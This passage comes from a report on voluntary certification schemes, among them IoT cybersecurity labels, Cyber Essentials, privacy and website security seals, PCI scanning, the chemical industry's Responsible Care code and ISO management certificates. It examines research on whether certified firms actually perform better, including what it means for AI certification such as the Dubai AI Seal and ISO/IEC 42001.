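The scheme is voluntary for most devices, but every home router sold in Singapore must meet Level 1. According to CAICT (2026), a Chinese research institute that tracks foreign rules, the minimum for routers will rise to Level 2 by the end of 2027. *Singapore Outlines Wholistic Plan to Strengthen Cybersecurity Framework* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, reports that the government is also considering requiring Level 2 for internet-connected cameras.

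The total of 870 therefore covers both manufacturers that had to apply and those that chose to, so it does not show how popular the label would be without the law. In February 2026, the newest entries in the public register, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, included two Asus routers at Level 2, although the law required only Level 1. Asus may have thought that buyers would value the higher level, or it may have expected the rule change that the government announced a few weeks later.

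Manufacturers can also use Singapore's label abroad. According to CAICT, Singapore has mutual recognition agreements with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Japan. Under the agreement with Japan, which took effect on 1 June 2026, each country accepts labels issued by the other (Digital Watch, *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*, 2026). Manufacturers can therefore spread the cost of one assessment over several markets. Malta's certificate, by contrast, had little value outside Malta's very small market.

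The United States planned a similar label for wireless consumer devices, the Cyber Trust Mark, but the scheme stalled before companies could apply. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the framework in March 2024. It conditionally approved eleven companies to issue labels and chose the testing company UL Solutions to coordinate them. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over concerns about UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China.

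UL withdrew in December, saying in a letter quoted in Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) that it had already delivered many of the foundations of the role. In April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance as the replacement (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). According to an FCC statement (2026) on the same day, the FCC and the alliance still had to finalise how the programme would work, more than two years after the framework. The American mark therefore offers no evidence for or against demand, but it does show that a manufacturer considering a new voluntary scheme has to allow for the chance that the scheme will not survive and the preparation will be wasted.

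### Certification under European data protection law

Article 42 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides for voluntary certification. A certificate covers particular uses of personal data, such as payroll processing, and does not automatically extend to a whole company or product. *GDPR certification*, a page by the consultancy TechGDPR, explains that a certified company still has all its legal obligations and that regulators can still investigate and punish it.

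This makes it hard to persuade companies to apply for the certificate. A company pays for an examination and takes on a duty to keep meeting the criteria, but gets no protection from fines in return. It may hope that the certificate will impress customers or that a regulator will take it into account, but neither is certain. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, a study of the GDPR's certification rules, found that uptake of such certificates depends on cost and commercial benefit, quality, endorsement by authorities, and reputation.

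In April 2026 European regulators gave companies a more definite reason to apply. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside Europe, especially those whose laws the EU has not recognised as giving adequate protection. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, approved a scheme called Europrivacy both as a European seal and as a tool for international transfers. The EDPB's *Certification* page lists the two approvals as separate opinions.

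A company outside Europe can now use the certificate as part of the legal basis for receiving European data, but it must also make binding and enforceable commitments, according to Europrivacy. National Technology News' *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers* (2026) describes this as a new route for companies in countries that the EU has not recognised. These companies can also rely on standard contract clauses, so the certificate will attract them only if it is cheaper or more convincing to their European partners.

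The mix of applicants can help show why companies apply, because the seal and transfer criteria come from the same scheme but only the transfer criteria have a direct legal use. If most applicants are foreign companies that receive European data, they are probably applying for the legal benefit. Reputation or customers' expectations must count for more than the sum at the start of this section suggests if European companies apply in similar numbers.

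### The Dubai AI Seal

Dubai's scheme is the closest of the five to a market in AI assurance, at least in name. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, a government body, launched the Dubai AI Seal in January 2025 to identify trustworthy AI companies. Any technology company licensed in Dubai that sells AI products or services can apply for free. From the start, companies needed the seal to work on government projects, according to Hit 96.7's *Dubai AI Seal to certify trusted artificial intelligence companies*.

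In October 2025 Dubai's finance department urged government bodies to give AI contracts only to companies with the seal, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers*. The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025) describes this as a reminder, which may mean that some departments had not been following the policy.

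Middle East AI News' *325 companies apply for Dubai AI Seal* reports that 325 companies applied within the programme's first year, roughly 40 per cent of the about 800 AI companies the government had identified. By contrast, Malta's AI certification had no applicants after nearly a year.

The Dubai and Maltese schemes differed in too many ways to credit the contract rule alone. Dubai charged nothing, while Maltese applicants had to pay for an audit. The schemes also examined different things. The highest of the Dubai seal's six grades goes to the companies that contribute most to the emirate's AI sector, economically and technologically. A large company could earn that grade by employing many people and investing heavily, which is little evidence that its software works. A hospital choosing software to sort X-rays would learn more from a modest code review than from the highest Dubai grade.

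The Dubai figures are evidence that a free certificate tied to a government contract will attract many applicants. They do not show that companies would accept a demanding examination on the same terms. Cyber Essentials Plus is better evidence for that, since about a third of certificate holders go beyond the questionnaire and let an assessor test their systems.

### Requirements, expectations and public trust

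The claim that uptake follows buyers' requirements rather than public trust is about half right, and the part about the public holds up well. Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes annual cyber security breaches survey* reports that in 2025 only 12 per cent of British businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, more than ten years after its launch. A certificate that most businesses don't recognise is unlikely to mean much to ordinary consumers, so its growth must depend on a smaller group of buyers who know what it is.

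Many of those buyers are certificate holders themselves. In the DSIT survey, 61 per cent of holders said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with 23 per cent of organisations that had never held a certificate. Only 15 per cent of holders required certificates from their suppliers and planned to continue, but another 33 per cent were considering it. Each new holder may therefore lead some of its suppliers to seek certification, even without a formal rule.

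Many companies seem to apply before anyone requires them to. Formal requirements explain the quick response in Dubai and some of Singapore's labels, but only part of British demand, where the fastest growth has come from companies that want to reassure customers. Requirements and reputation are also less distinct than the sum at the start implied. A company that never sees a tender requiring the certificate may still be right to expect its largest customer to ask for it soon.

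Certification rates by company size fit this explanation but do not prove it. Large British employers are more than thirty times as likely to hold a certificate as the smallest firms. Government contracts do not seem to explain the gap, since about the same share of holders in every size group in the survey, from 34 to 38 per cent, named a contract requirement as their main reason. Large companies also have security staff who can handle the application, and the fee hardly matters to them.

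The British government is about to test how much price matters. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75 per cent discount in November 2026, cutting the price of the basic certificate to between £80 and £125 plus VAT for small and medium-sized businesses. The government also offers free certification to smaller suppliers of the more than 230 companies that have signed its Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to requiring the certificate in their supply chains.

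If the discount alone brings in many very small firms, cost was a bigger obstacle than the low fee suggested. If most new holders are suppliers to companies that signed the pledge, they probably applied because buyers required it, although the free offer will make this harder to establish. Holders interviewed for the DSIT evaluation complained most often about the cost of the changes needed to qualify, which the discount does not reduce.

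### Whether Cyber Essentials makes companies safer

In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK technology minister said that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials were 92 per cent less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. Narayan (2025), another technology minister, repeated the figure in a written answer to Parliament, and acknowledged in the same answer that the government holds no data on whether certified organisations had reported a cyber incident in the previous year.

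An earlier version of the comparison is better documented. The DSIT evaluation cites a figure from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that owns the scheme, of an 80 per cent reduction based on claims in 2022. The figure compares certified and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. Using the same policy rules out differences in what the insurance covers, but not differences between the companies themselves.

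A selection effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If certified companies are 92 per cent less likely to claim, they make about 8 claims for every 100 made by a similar number of uncertified companies. For certification to have had no effect, the companies that applied would already have needed to be about twelve times less likely to claim, which is a large difference for careful management alone to produce.

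But other differences could widen the gap. Certified British organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra cost. The uncertified companies with the same policy presumably bought it, and companies that expect trouble have more reason to buy insurance. Some certified companies told the evaluators that they already had better cover elsewhere, so they might claim on that policy after an attack. Neither ministers nor the evaluation gives the number of claims behind the percentages, so it is hard to judge how much chance contributed.

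There is better evidence that the controls work when companies apply them. DSIT cites research by Such and colleagues, which found that the five controls dealt with 99 per cent of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, the controls dealt fully with 69 per cent of the weaknesses and partly with another 29 per cent. This suggests that, at least for basic attacks, the scheme's main problem is not means-ends decoupling, in which companies apply controls that fail to achieve their purpose. However, a company can adopt the controls without buying a certificate. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of businesses said they had controls in all five areas, many times the share that were certified.

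The evaluation compared 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, to try to find out what certification adds. The researchers weighted the second group to resemble the first in size and location, but could not match individual organisations on anything else. Only 6 per cent of the organisations they telephoned for the comparison took part. Nearly all the results are opinions, because companies seldom know how many attacks they have prevented.

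These favourable opinions are hard to interpret. Some 82 per cent of holders were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But when researchers asked how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, those answers mean certification changed very little. The researchers suggest that holders may have been more careful to begin with, or may overestimate what they would have done without the scheme.

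Both are plausible, but the evaluation treats confidence inconsistently. Holders and non-holders were almost equally likely to say that their organisation took security seriously (96 and 94 per cent). The researchers suggested that non-holders were probably overconfident, but counted holders' confidence as a benefit of the scheme. Without a measure of actual security, there is no good reason to believe one group more than the other.

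Some of the interviews are more persuasive because they describe specific changes. One large company discovered through the scheme 500 to 600 machines that were near the end of their supported life and that nobody had been tracking. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, found faults during its Plus assessment that it could then fix. These cases show that certification can improve security, but not how often.

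A better study would have followed organisations from before certification until at least a year afterwards. The evaluators considered this but chose the comparison survey, partly because it was quicker. The government already knows who holds certificates. If it could match that list to insurance claims from before and after each company's first certificate, it could separate much of the selection effect from the effect of the scheme.

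### Applicants who want only the certificate

A purchasing rule leads careless companies to apply, as well as careful ones. The careless ones would benefit most from a real examination, but they also have the strongest reason to look for a way around it.

There is direct evidence that some companies do. *Important Update* (2026), published early that year by IASME, which runs Cyber Essentials for the government, describes what IASME's audits found in Plus assessments, which are supposed to be the scheme's strictest. The assessor tests a random sample of devices and tells the company which updates are missing. A small number of companies had installed the updates on those devices only and passed the retest with the rest of their computers still exposed, which is a case of symbol-substance decoupling.

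IASME changed the rules from April 2026. After a failed first test, the assessor now checks the original devices and a new random sample, and a company that fails again loses its basic certificate as well. Companies also may not change their questionnaire answers after the Plus test has shown them to be wrong. These changes are sensible, and the scheme deserves credit because its operator found and published the problem. But they don't help much with the basic level, where about two thirds of holders stop and nobody tests devices.

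In the DSIT interviews, a few organisations said that they did not trust self-assessment and wanted to see a Plus certificate. Certificate holders who check their suppliers' security estimated that a basic certificate cut the time this takes by 22 per cent, and a Plus certificate by 32 per cent. But one large company said that no customer had ever let it skip the rest of a security questionnaire because it was certified. Buyers who keep asking questions probably regard the certificate as a minimum requirement.

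It is less clear that contract requirements cause paper compliance. Only four of the 33 organisations interviewed said the scheme had made no difference to how seriously they took security. They gave several reasons, one of which was that it was a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. IASME does not say whether the companies that updated only the tested devices were trying to win contracts. It could find out by comparing the reasons on their application forms with those of other Plus applicants. If companies with a contract at stake failed the new random retest more often, buyers would have good reason to require the tested level whenever they require a certificate.

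## Which companies seek a seal, and what it tells a buyer

A certificate can attract the wrong companies even when no purchasing rule pushes them to apply. Suppose two online shops, both unknown to most of their visitors, are considering a seal that costs €5,000 a year. The honest shop gets much of its business from returning customers, so the seal would add only €8,000 to its yearly profit before the fee. The dishonest shop sells its visitors' email addresses to spammers and depends on strangers who have not yet learnt to avoid it, so the seal would add €20,000. Both shops apply if the operator checks very little. If the operator then doubles the fee to €10,000, the honest shop drops out and the dishonest one keeps the seal.

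Economists call this adverse selection, because the offer mainly attracts the people the other side least wants to deal with. A high price doesn't prevent it when good and bad sellers pay the same.

Now suppose the fee is €5,000 again, but the operator makes every holder stop selling addresses and checks that it has stopped. This costs the honest shop nothing. The dishonest shop would give up, say, €30,000 a year, which is more than the seal is worth to it, so it doesn't apply. Only honest shops now hold the seal, even if the operator never rejects an application. The economist Michael Spence built his theory of signalling on this condition in 1973. His main example was education, which can signal a worker's ability to employers if able people find it easier to acquire.

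A signed promise to test thoroughly would cost the company that sells X-ray software the same whether or not it had done any testing. Providing test records would be much more expensive for a careless company than for one that had already tested, because the careless company would have to run the tests first.

### Edelman's study of privacy seals

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman 2009) examines two privacy seals that American websites used in the 2000s for signs of adverse selection. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, included Microsoft and eBay among its members and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnline belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations, and required applicants to join a local branch and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The fees were similar, at up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and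 $7,000 for BBBOnline, so the main difference was how closely each issuer checked applicants.

The sample was roughly half a million of the most popular websites, as measured by a large American internet provider. To judge which sites deserved trust, Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. The systems also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

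| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One innocent explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated websites, which can fail an automated test in more ways than a simple page. To test this, Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant. It also remained when Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and type of address.

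The BBBOnline result is much weaker evidence. SiteAdvisor found 3 untrustworthy sites among its 287, compared with about 7 expected at the general rate, but the difference is not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the good result also holds among complicated sites, but the paper's table estimates that BBBOnline members were less trustworthy than other complicated sites, again without statistical significance. In the full sample, BBBOnline clearly avoided a problem as large as TRUSTe's, but it is uncertain whether its members were better than average.

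BBBOnline's stricter checking also limited the size of its privacy programme. It had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

### What a buyer should conclude from the seal

Edelman shows that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones. In the sample, 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, about 2.2 times the rate among trustworthy sites (0.17 per cent).

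A visitor can use this ratio to update an earlier estimate. Before looking for a seal, the visitor knows that the sample has about 1 bad site for every 39 good ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

odds that the site is bad = 1/39 × 0.38/0.17 ≈ 1/17

The risk rises from 2.5 to 5.4 per cent. By the same calculation, the odds for the BBBOnline seal are about 0.4 times as high, and the risk falls from 2.5 to 1 per cent, if the small sample is a fair guide.

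A seal matters more where bad sites are common. Suppose a fifth of the sites offering free gifts are untrustworthy, and the two ratios are the same among these sites. A site with the TRUSTe seal would then have a 36 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, and one with the BBBOnline seal about 9 per cent. A visitor would learn almost nothing from a missing TRUSTe seal, because more than 99 per cent of all sites didn't have one.

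Even so, about 95 per cent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal passed SiteAdvisor's tests. A sensible buyer would not have avoided all of them, but would have been wrong to be less careful because of the seal.

### TRUSTe's defence

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study, which reported the same rates. TRUSTe said that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. If so, TRUSTe did more than collect fees. But these figures don't show how serious the changes were, and the applicants could still have been worse than average to begin with.

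TRUSTe also objected to judging sites by SiteAdvisor, which it considered a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe certified that a site disclosed how it used personal data and gave people a choice. Its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them and still fail SiteAdvisor's test.

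This is a fair objection to using the study to measure how well TRUSTe enforced its rules, but it is much less persuasive as a defence of the seal, since few shoppers would have known how narrow the rules were. Maxmoolah, a site that offered "free" gifts, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share addresses with other companies. A test address received 485 different emails a week. The site may have followed its policy exactly, in which case this was means-ends decoupling, because the site kept to the rules but its visitors were no better protected.

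In response to Edelman's four examples, TRUSTe said that Maxmoolah and Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent, had left the programme. It said a third site had been listed as a member by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification programme. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along.

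The two sides also disagreed about enforcement. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints in TRUSTe's published reports since January 2003 and found none that had led TRUSTe to require a member to change anything. TRUSTe said complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public removal of Gratis Internet, which the State of New York later sued. Edelman said TRUSTe had earlier cleared Gratis after users complained, and that the New York case revealed Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million people in breach of its own policy. The US Federal Trade Commission eventually brought a case against TRUSTe.

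Edelman argues that honest companies kept paying for the seal, even if it was a bad sign, because some users learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that wanted to head off government regulation of privacy, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation these members had built. The membership records fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. These rates cover all members, not only the popular sites in the main comparison. However, Edelman had to apply recent ratings to old lists, so a company that was honest in 2000 but later became untrustworthy would be counted as untrustworthy in 2000 too.

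A new AI seal could follow the same path. If well-known developers join first, buyers will come to trust the seal because of products that would have been good without it. A weak developer that joins later will then benefit most from that trust.

### Security seals and the deliberately vulnerable shop

TRUSTe's seal concerned how a site treated its customers' data. Other companies sell seals meant to show that a website is secure against attackers. *The value of a website security seal* (2013), by the seal seller SiteLock, argues that customers need not take the owner's word that a site is secure, because a website has to earn a good seal, usually through round-the-clock scanning, and independent experts do the testing.

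In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues tested such claims for ten seal providers, which charged between $84 and $2,388 a year. They built an online shop with twelve security faults and bought seals, or obtained free trials, from eight of the providers. One fault was a textbook SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker type database commands into a web page and have the site run them. Only half of the providers found it. The best provider found 5 of the 11 faults its service covered, and two providers found none.

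The results are poor partly because automated scanning is hard. Van Goethem and colleagues ran three popular scanning programs on the same shop, and these found five or six of the 11 vulnerabilities, only slightly more than the best provider. Seal providers also have a commercial reason to ignore doubtful findings, because a false alarm can remove the seal from a paying customer's website.

A dishonest shop owner could hide even faults the scanners would otherwise detect, because the providers' scans came from recognisable internet addresses. Van Goethem and colleagues added two lines to the server's settings that sent every provider's scanner to a harmless page, while ordinary visitors still saw the faulty shop. An owner could therefore keep the seal without securing the shop, a form of symbol-substance decoupling that takes much less effort than repairs. The seal failed Spence's condition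 because a careless owner could get it with less effort than a careful one who made the repairs.

Van Goethem and colleagues examined whether sites with seals were more secure. They found 8,302 such sites and matched 2,238 of them with sites of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal. They then compared nine signs of good or bad security practice that an outsider can see without attacking a site. Six showed no significant difference. Sites with seals were better at protecting the cookies that keep users logged in (42 against 30 per cent), but worse on two other protections, including one that stops outsiders from submitting forms in a user's name (6 against 12 per cent).

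Unlike Edelman's, these seal holders were not clearly worse than other sites, so seeing the seal should not have changed a buyer's estimate of a site's security much. But the visible signs are only a rough guide to whether a site can be broken into, and the matching could not account for every difference between companies.

The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them. Nine agreed, and the researchers found severe faults in seven after a day's work on each. Four of the nine were shops, and at three of these the researchers could order goods or services at prices they chose. The test shows that a site with a seal could still have severe faults. It doesn't show that sites with seals were less secure than others, because the researchers tested no sites without seals and the nine volunteers may not be typical.

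Withdrawing a security seal can alert attackers to a fault without warning shoppers. When a site failed a scan and did not fix the fault in time, most providers replaced the seal with an invisible image. Shoppers could not distinguish such a site from one that had never bought a seal, but an attacker who visited every day could notice the change and learn which sites were vulnerable. Over two months, the seals of 333 sites disappeared or reappeared. Leaving the seal in place would have hidden the fault from attackers but misled customers.

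The paper anonymises the providers' results in the shop test and includes no replies from them. It describes products on sale around 2014, some of which were already changing. McAfee, for example, split its service during the research and began to offer a seal for passing the malware scan alone.

### Payment-card certificates, which shops cannot avoid

Banks require online shops that handle card payments to have a certificate showing that they meet a security standard set by the card companies. Because this certificate isn't voluntary, differences between applicants and non-applicants matter much less. The scheme therefore shows whether requiring a certificate is enough to make it informative.

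For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built a test shop with 35 faults, 29 of which an outside scanner could in principle detect. Industry rules require a shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, fixed only what each company required, and ordered another scan. Four of the six companies had approval from the PCI Security Standards Council, which manages the standard.

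| Scanner | Price | Approved by the council | Faults found, of 29 | Faults fixed before it passed the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | yes | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | yes | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | $67 a month | no | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | $495 a year | yes | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | $250 a year | yes | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | no | 16 | 9 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious faults. Price was a poor guide to strictness. The most expensive scanner required fewer repairs before passing the shop than the cheapest approved one did. Scanner 4 used that expensive scanner's technology and gave the same results at a sixth of the price.

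Scanners missed some faults and were lenient about others. For example, all six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only scanners 2 and 5 made the shop close it. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning company may earn more, because frustrated customers can leave a strict one.

They then ran a lighter set of 17 tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments, and found that 86 per cent had at least one fault that should have prevented certification. They could not see the sites' certificates, but assumed that most had passed a scan because banks demand it. The 86 per cent figure may also overstate the danger. The most common disqualifying fault, on 63 per cent of the sites, was a missing check on program code loaded from elsewhere, which takes some effort to exploit. More immediate dangers were less common. Fourteen per cent of the sites sent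 sensitive information without encryption, and 9 per cent ran a vulnerable version of a remote-access program.

The council's response was more constructive than TRUSTe's. It passed the paper to the companies that run the test sites it uses to approve scanners. It said it routinely warned or removed scanning companies after complaints from their customers, and was trying to stop scanners from learning to pass its tests. It also pointed out that outsiders cannot test for some faults without risking disruption to a working shop. Rahaman and colleagues think central supervision makes improvement realistic, because a single body can tighten the rules for every scanner. Their measurements date from 2019, so they cannot show whether the council has since tightened them.

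If a law made AI certification compulsory, buyers would likewise depend entirely on the quality of the examination.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

Most users of the websites Edelman studied were making small purchases. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows a similar pattern among large companies with a great deal at stake. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices. They assessed their own progress without outside checks, and by the time of the first large study the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The programme was a code of conduct rather than a certificate, but membership offered companies a similar way to reassure the public.

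King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They measured each facility's emissions using the companies' reports to the government on toxic chemical releases, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They then compared those emissions with the level expected for the facility's size and type of production.

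Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than similar companies, were large or well known, or operated in a dirtier part of the industry. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies gain most from membership because it gives them some protection when critics or courts ask whether they took reasonable care.

The membership figures for 1990 are weak evidence for this motive because the programme was compulsory for the trade association's existing members, many of which had presumably joined the association for other reasons. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are stronger evidence because they knew about the code when they applied. They too were dirtier than the companies that stayed out, but by less.

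King and Lenox also found that members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The result was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about saying that the programme made members worse, and are more confident that it did not make them better. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Even so, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period.

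Later research points in the same direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To try to remove the selection effect, they used factors that influenced a company's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. If that is right, the code may have relieved companies of pressure to improve, as well as attracting dirty ones.

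Defenders of the programme said it was changing. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes one of them, Yosie, as saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

This change let researchers test whether outside checking would fix a weak code. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other plants in a sample of 821 between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Certification may have had an effect too small to detect, but the result gives little support to the idea that adding an auditor is enough to fix a weak code.

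The code's content may be part of the reason. King and Lenox note that the original version required companies to work continuously on reducing waste but set no minimum reduction, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. An auditor checking such a requirement could confirm that a company had a waste-reduction programme without learning whether the company polluted less.

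## What ISO management certificates check, and whether certified companies perform better

The world's most common certificates also check a company's programmes, not its results. They are based on ISO's management system standards, which cover who is responsible for what, which risks managers have considered, what staff write down and how the company corrects its mistakes. King and colleagues note in a working paper that these standards "do not constrain the quality or nature of business outputs".

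ISO counts valid certificates every year. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the results, reports that companies held 1,474,118 certificates for quality management (ISO 9001), 676,232 for environmental management (ISO 14001) and 96,709 for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) announced a newer edition, which counts certificates valid on 31 December 2025.

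The recorded number of ISO 9001 certificates rose 76 per cent in 2024 because Chinese certificates were missing from the 2023 count, as Kline explains in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*. China had 651,851 certificates in 2024. Without them, the total is about 822,000, slightly lower than the year before.

### From the scope statement to renewal

Suppose the company that makes the X-ray software also sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and wants certification under ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's management standard for AI. It starts by writing a scope statement.

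The company has a lot of freedom in choosing what its certificate covers. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, note that an ISO 27001 certificate can cover anything from one local office to a whole corporation. The X-ray company might limit its scope to "the development and operation of the patient chatbot at head office". Its website can then truthfully announce an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although the audit did not cover the X-ray software. A hospital that buys the X-ray software because of the certificate is relying on an audit of how the company develops and runs its chatbot.

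A company may choose a narrow scope in good faith as a first step. In February 2026, Integral Ad Science's *IAS Achieves ISO 42001:2023 Recertification for AI Management System* (2026) announced that the advertising technology company had extended its certificate to the AI in two more services, one of which deals with ad fraud. Until then, customers of the fraud service would have been wrong to think that the certificate covered it.

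The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents, including its AI policy, its risk assessment and the list of controls it has adopted, with its reasons for leaving others out. In the second, the auditor checks whether staff do what the documents describe. For ISO/IEC 42001, this means interviewing staff, watching them work and collecting records, which usually takes one to three weeks depending on the scope, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*.

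The auditor can look at only some of the records. Suppose engineers changed the chatbot 200 times in a year and skipped the required approval for ten of the changes. If the auditor picks ten changes at random, there is a 59 per cent chance that all ten were approved. If the engineers had skipped half of the approvals, the chance of missing the problem would be less than one in a thousand. An audit will therefore usually find a procedure that nobody follows but often miss occasional lapses, and in medicine one lapse may be enough to hurt someone.

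The auditor reports any gap between the requirements and the company's practice as a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the whole system works, while a minor one is a more isolated failure. In both cases the company has to look for the cause and address it. For example, if three changes went live without approval because the responsible manager was on holiday, the company has to appoint a deputy as well as approve the changes afterwards. The certification body issues the certificate once the company has dealt with the nonconformities.

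The certificate normally lasts three years. An auditor returns for a smaller surveillance audit in the second and third years, and the company needs a full recertification audit to renew. The chatbot's model may change many times between visits. These surveillance audits can show whether the company followed its own procedure for those changes, but not whether the latest version gives better answers than the last.

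Özmen and colleagues cite estimates that a first ISO 27001 certificate takes 6 to 18 months to obtain and costs more than €50,000, including training, consultants and audit fees. A company that spends this much has probably changed something about how it works, but the change may be mostly in its paperwork.

### Growth after ISO 9001

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with those that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among surviving companies, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings also grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

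The matching makes this much stronger evidence than a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies. But it can't remove every selection effect, because researchers can match companies only on what they can observe. For example, a company that has just won a large customer, or expects to, may seek a certificate because it is about to grow.

Certification could also cause growth without improving the company's work. If large manufacturers buy only from suppliers with ISO 9001, a new certificate brings in orders even if the audit changed nothing in the factory. Buyers, unlike the company's owner, have reason to care which explanation is right, because a company can survive and increase its sales while selling mediocre products.

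### Emissions at ISO 14001 plants

Emissions are a better outcome for a buyer or regulator to study, because environmental management should reduce them and outsiders can get figures for many plants. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) analysed more than 3,000 facilities that US law regulates as major sources of air pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak swords" are the standard's weak monitoring and penalties, which might have led companies to get certified and then do nothing.

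In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a related paper on about 3,700 American facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. A management system is well suited to this task because the law had already set the limits. A plant needed reliable routines for staying within them, but did not have to decide how much pollution was acceptable.

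These results are more favourable than those for Responsible Care. ISO 14001 required an outside audit from the start, but that is unlikely to fully explain the difference, because Vidovic and colleagues found no discernible effect when Responsible Care added one.

Other researchers have not found the same benefit from ISO 14001. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists four studies that found no relationship between adoption and environmental performance, including one by King, Lenox and a third author. Nemati and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how much a plant pollutes before certification. A very dirty plant might seek the certificate to reduce public pressure and inspections, and then have little reason to do more. If so, averaging such plants with cleaner ones could hide a real improvement at some plants.

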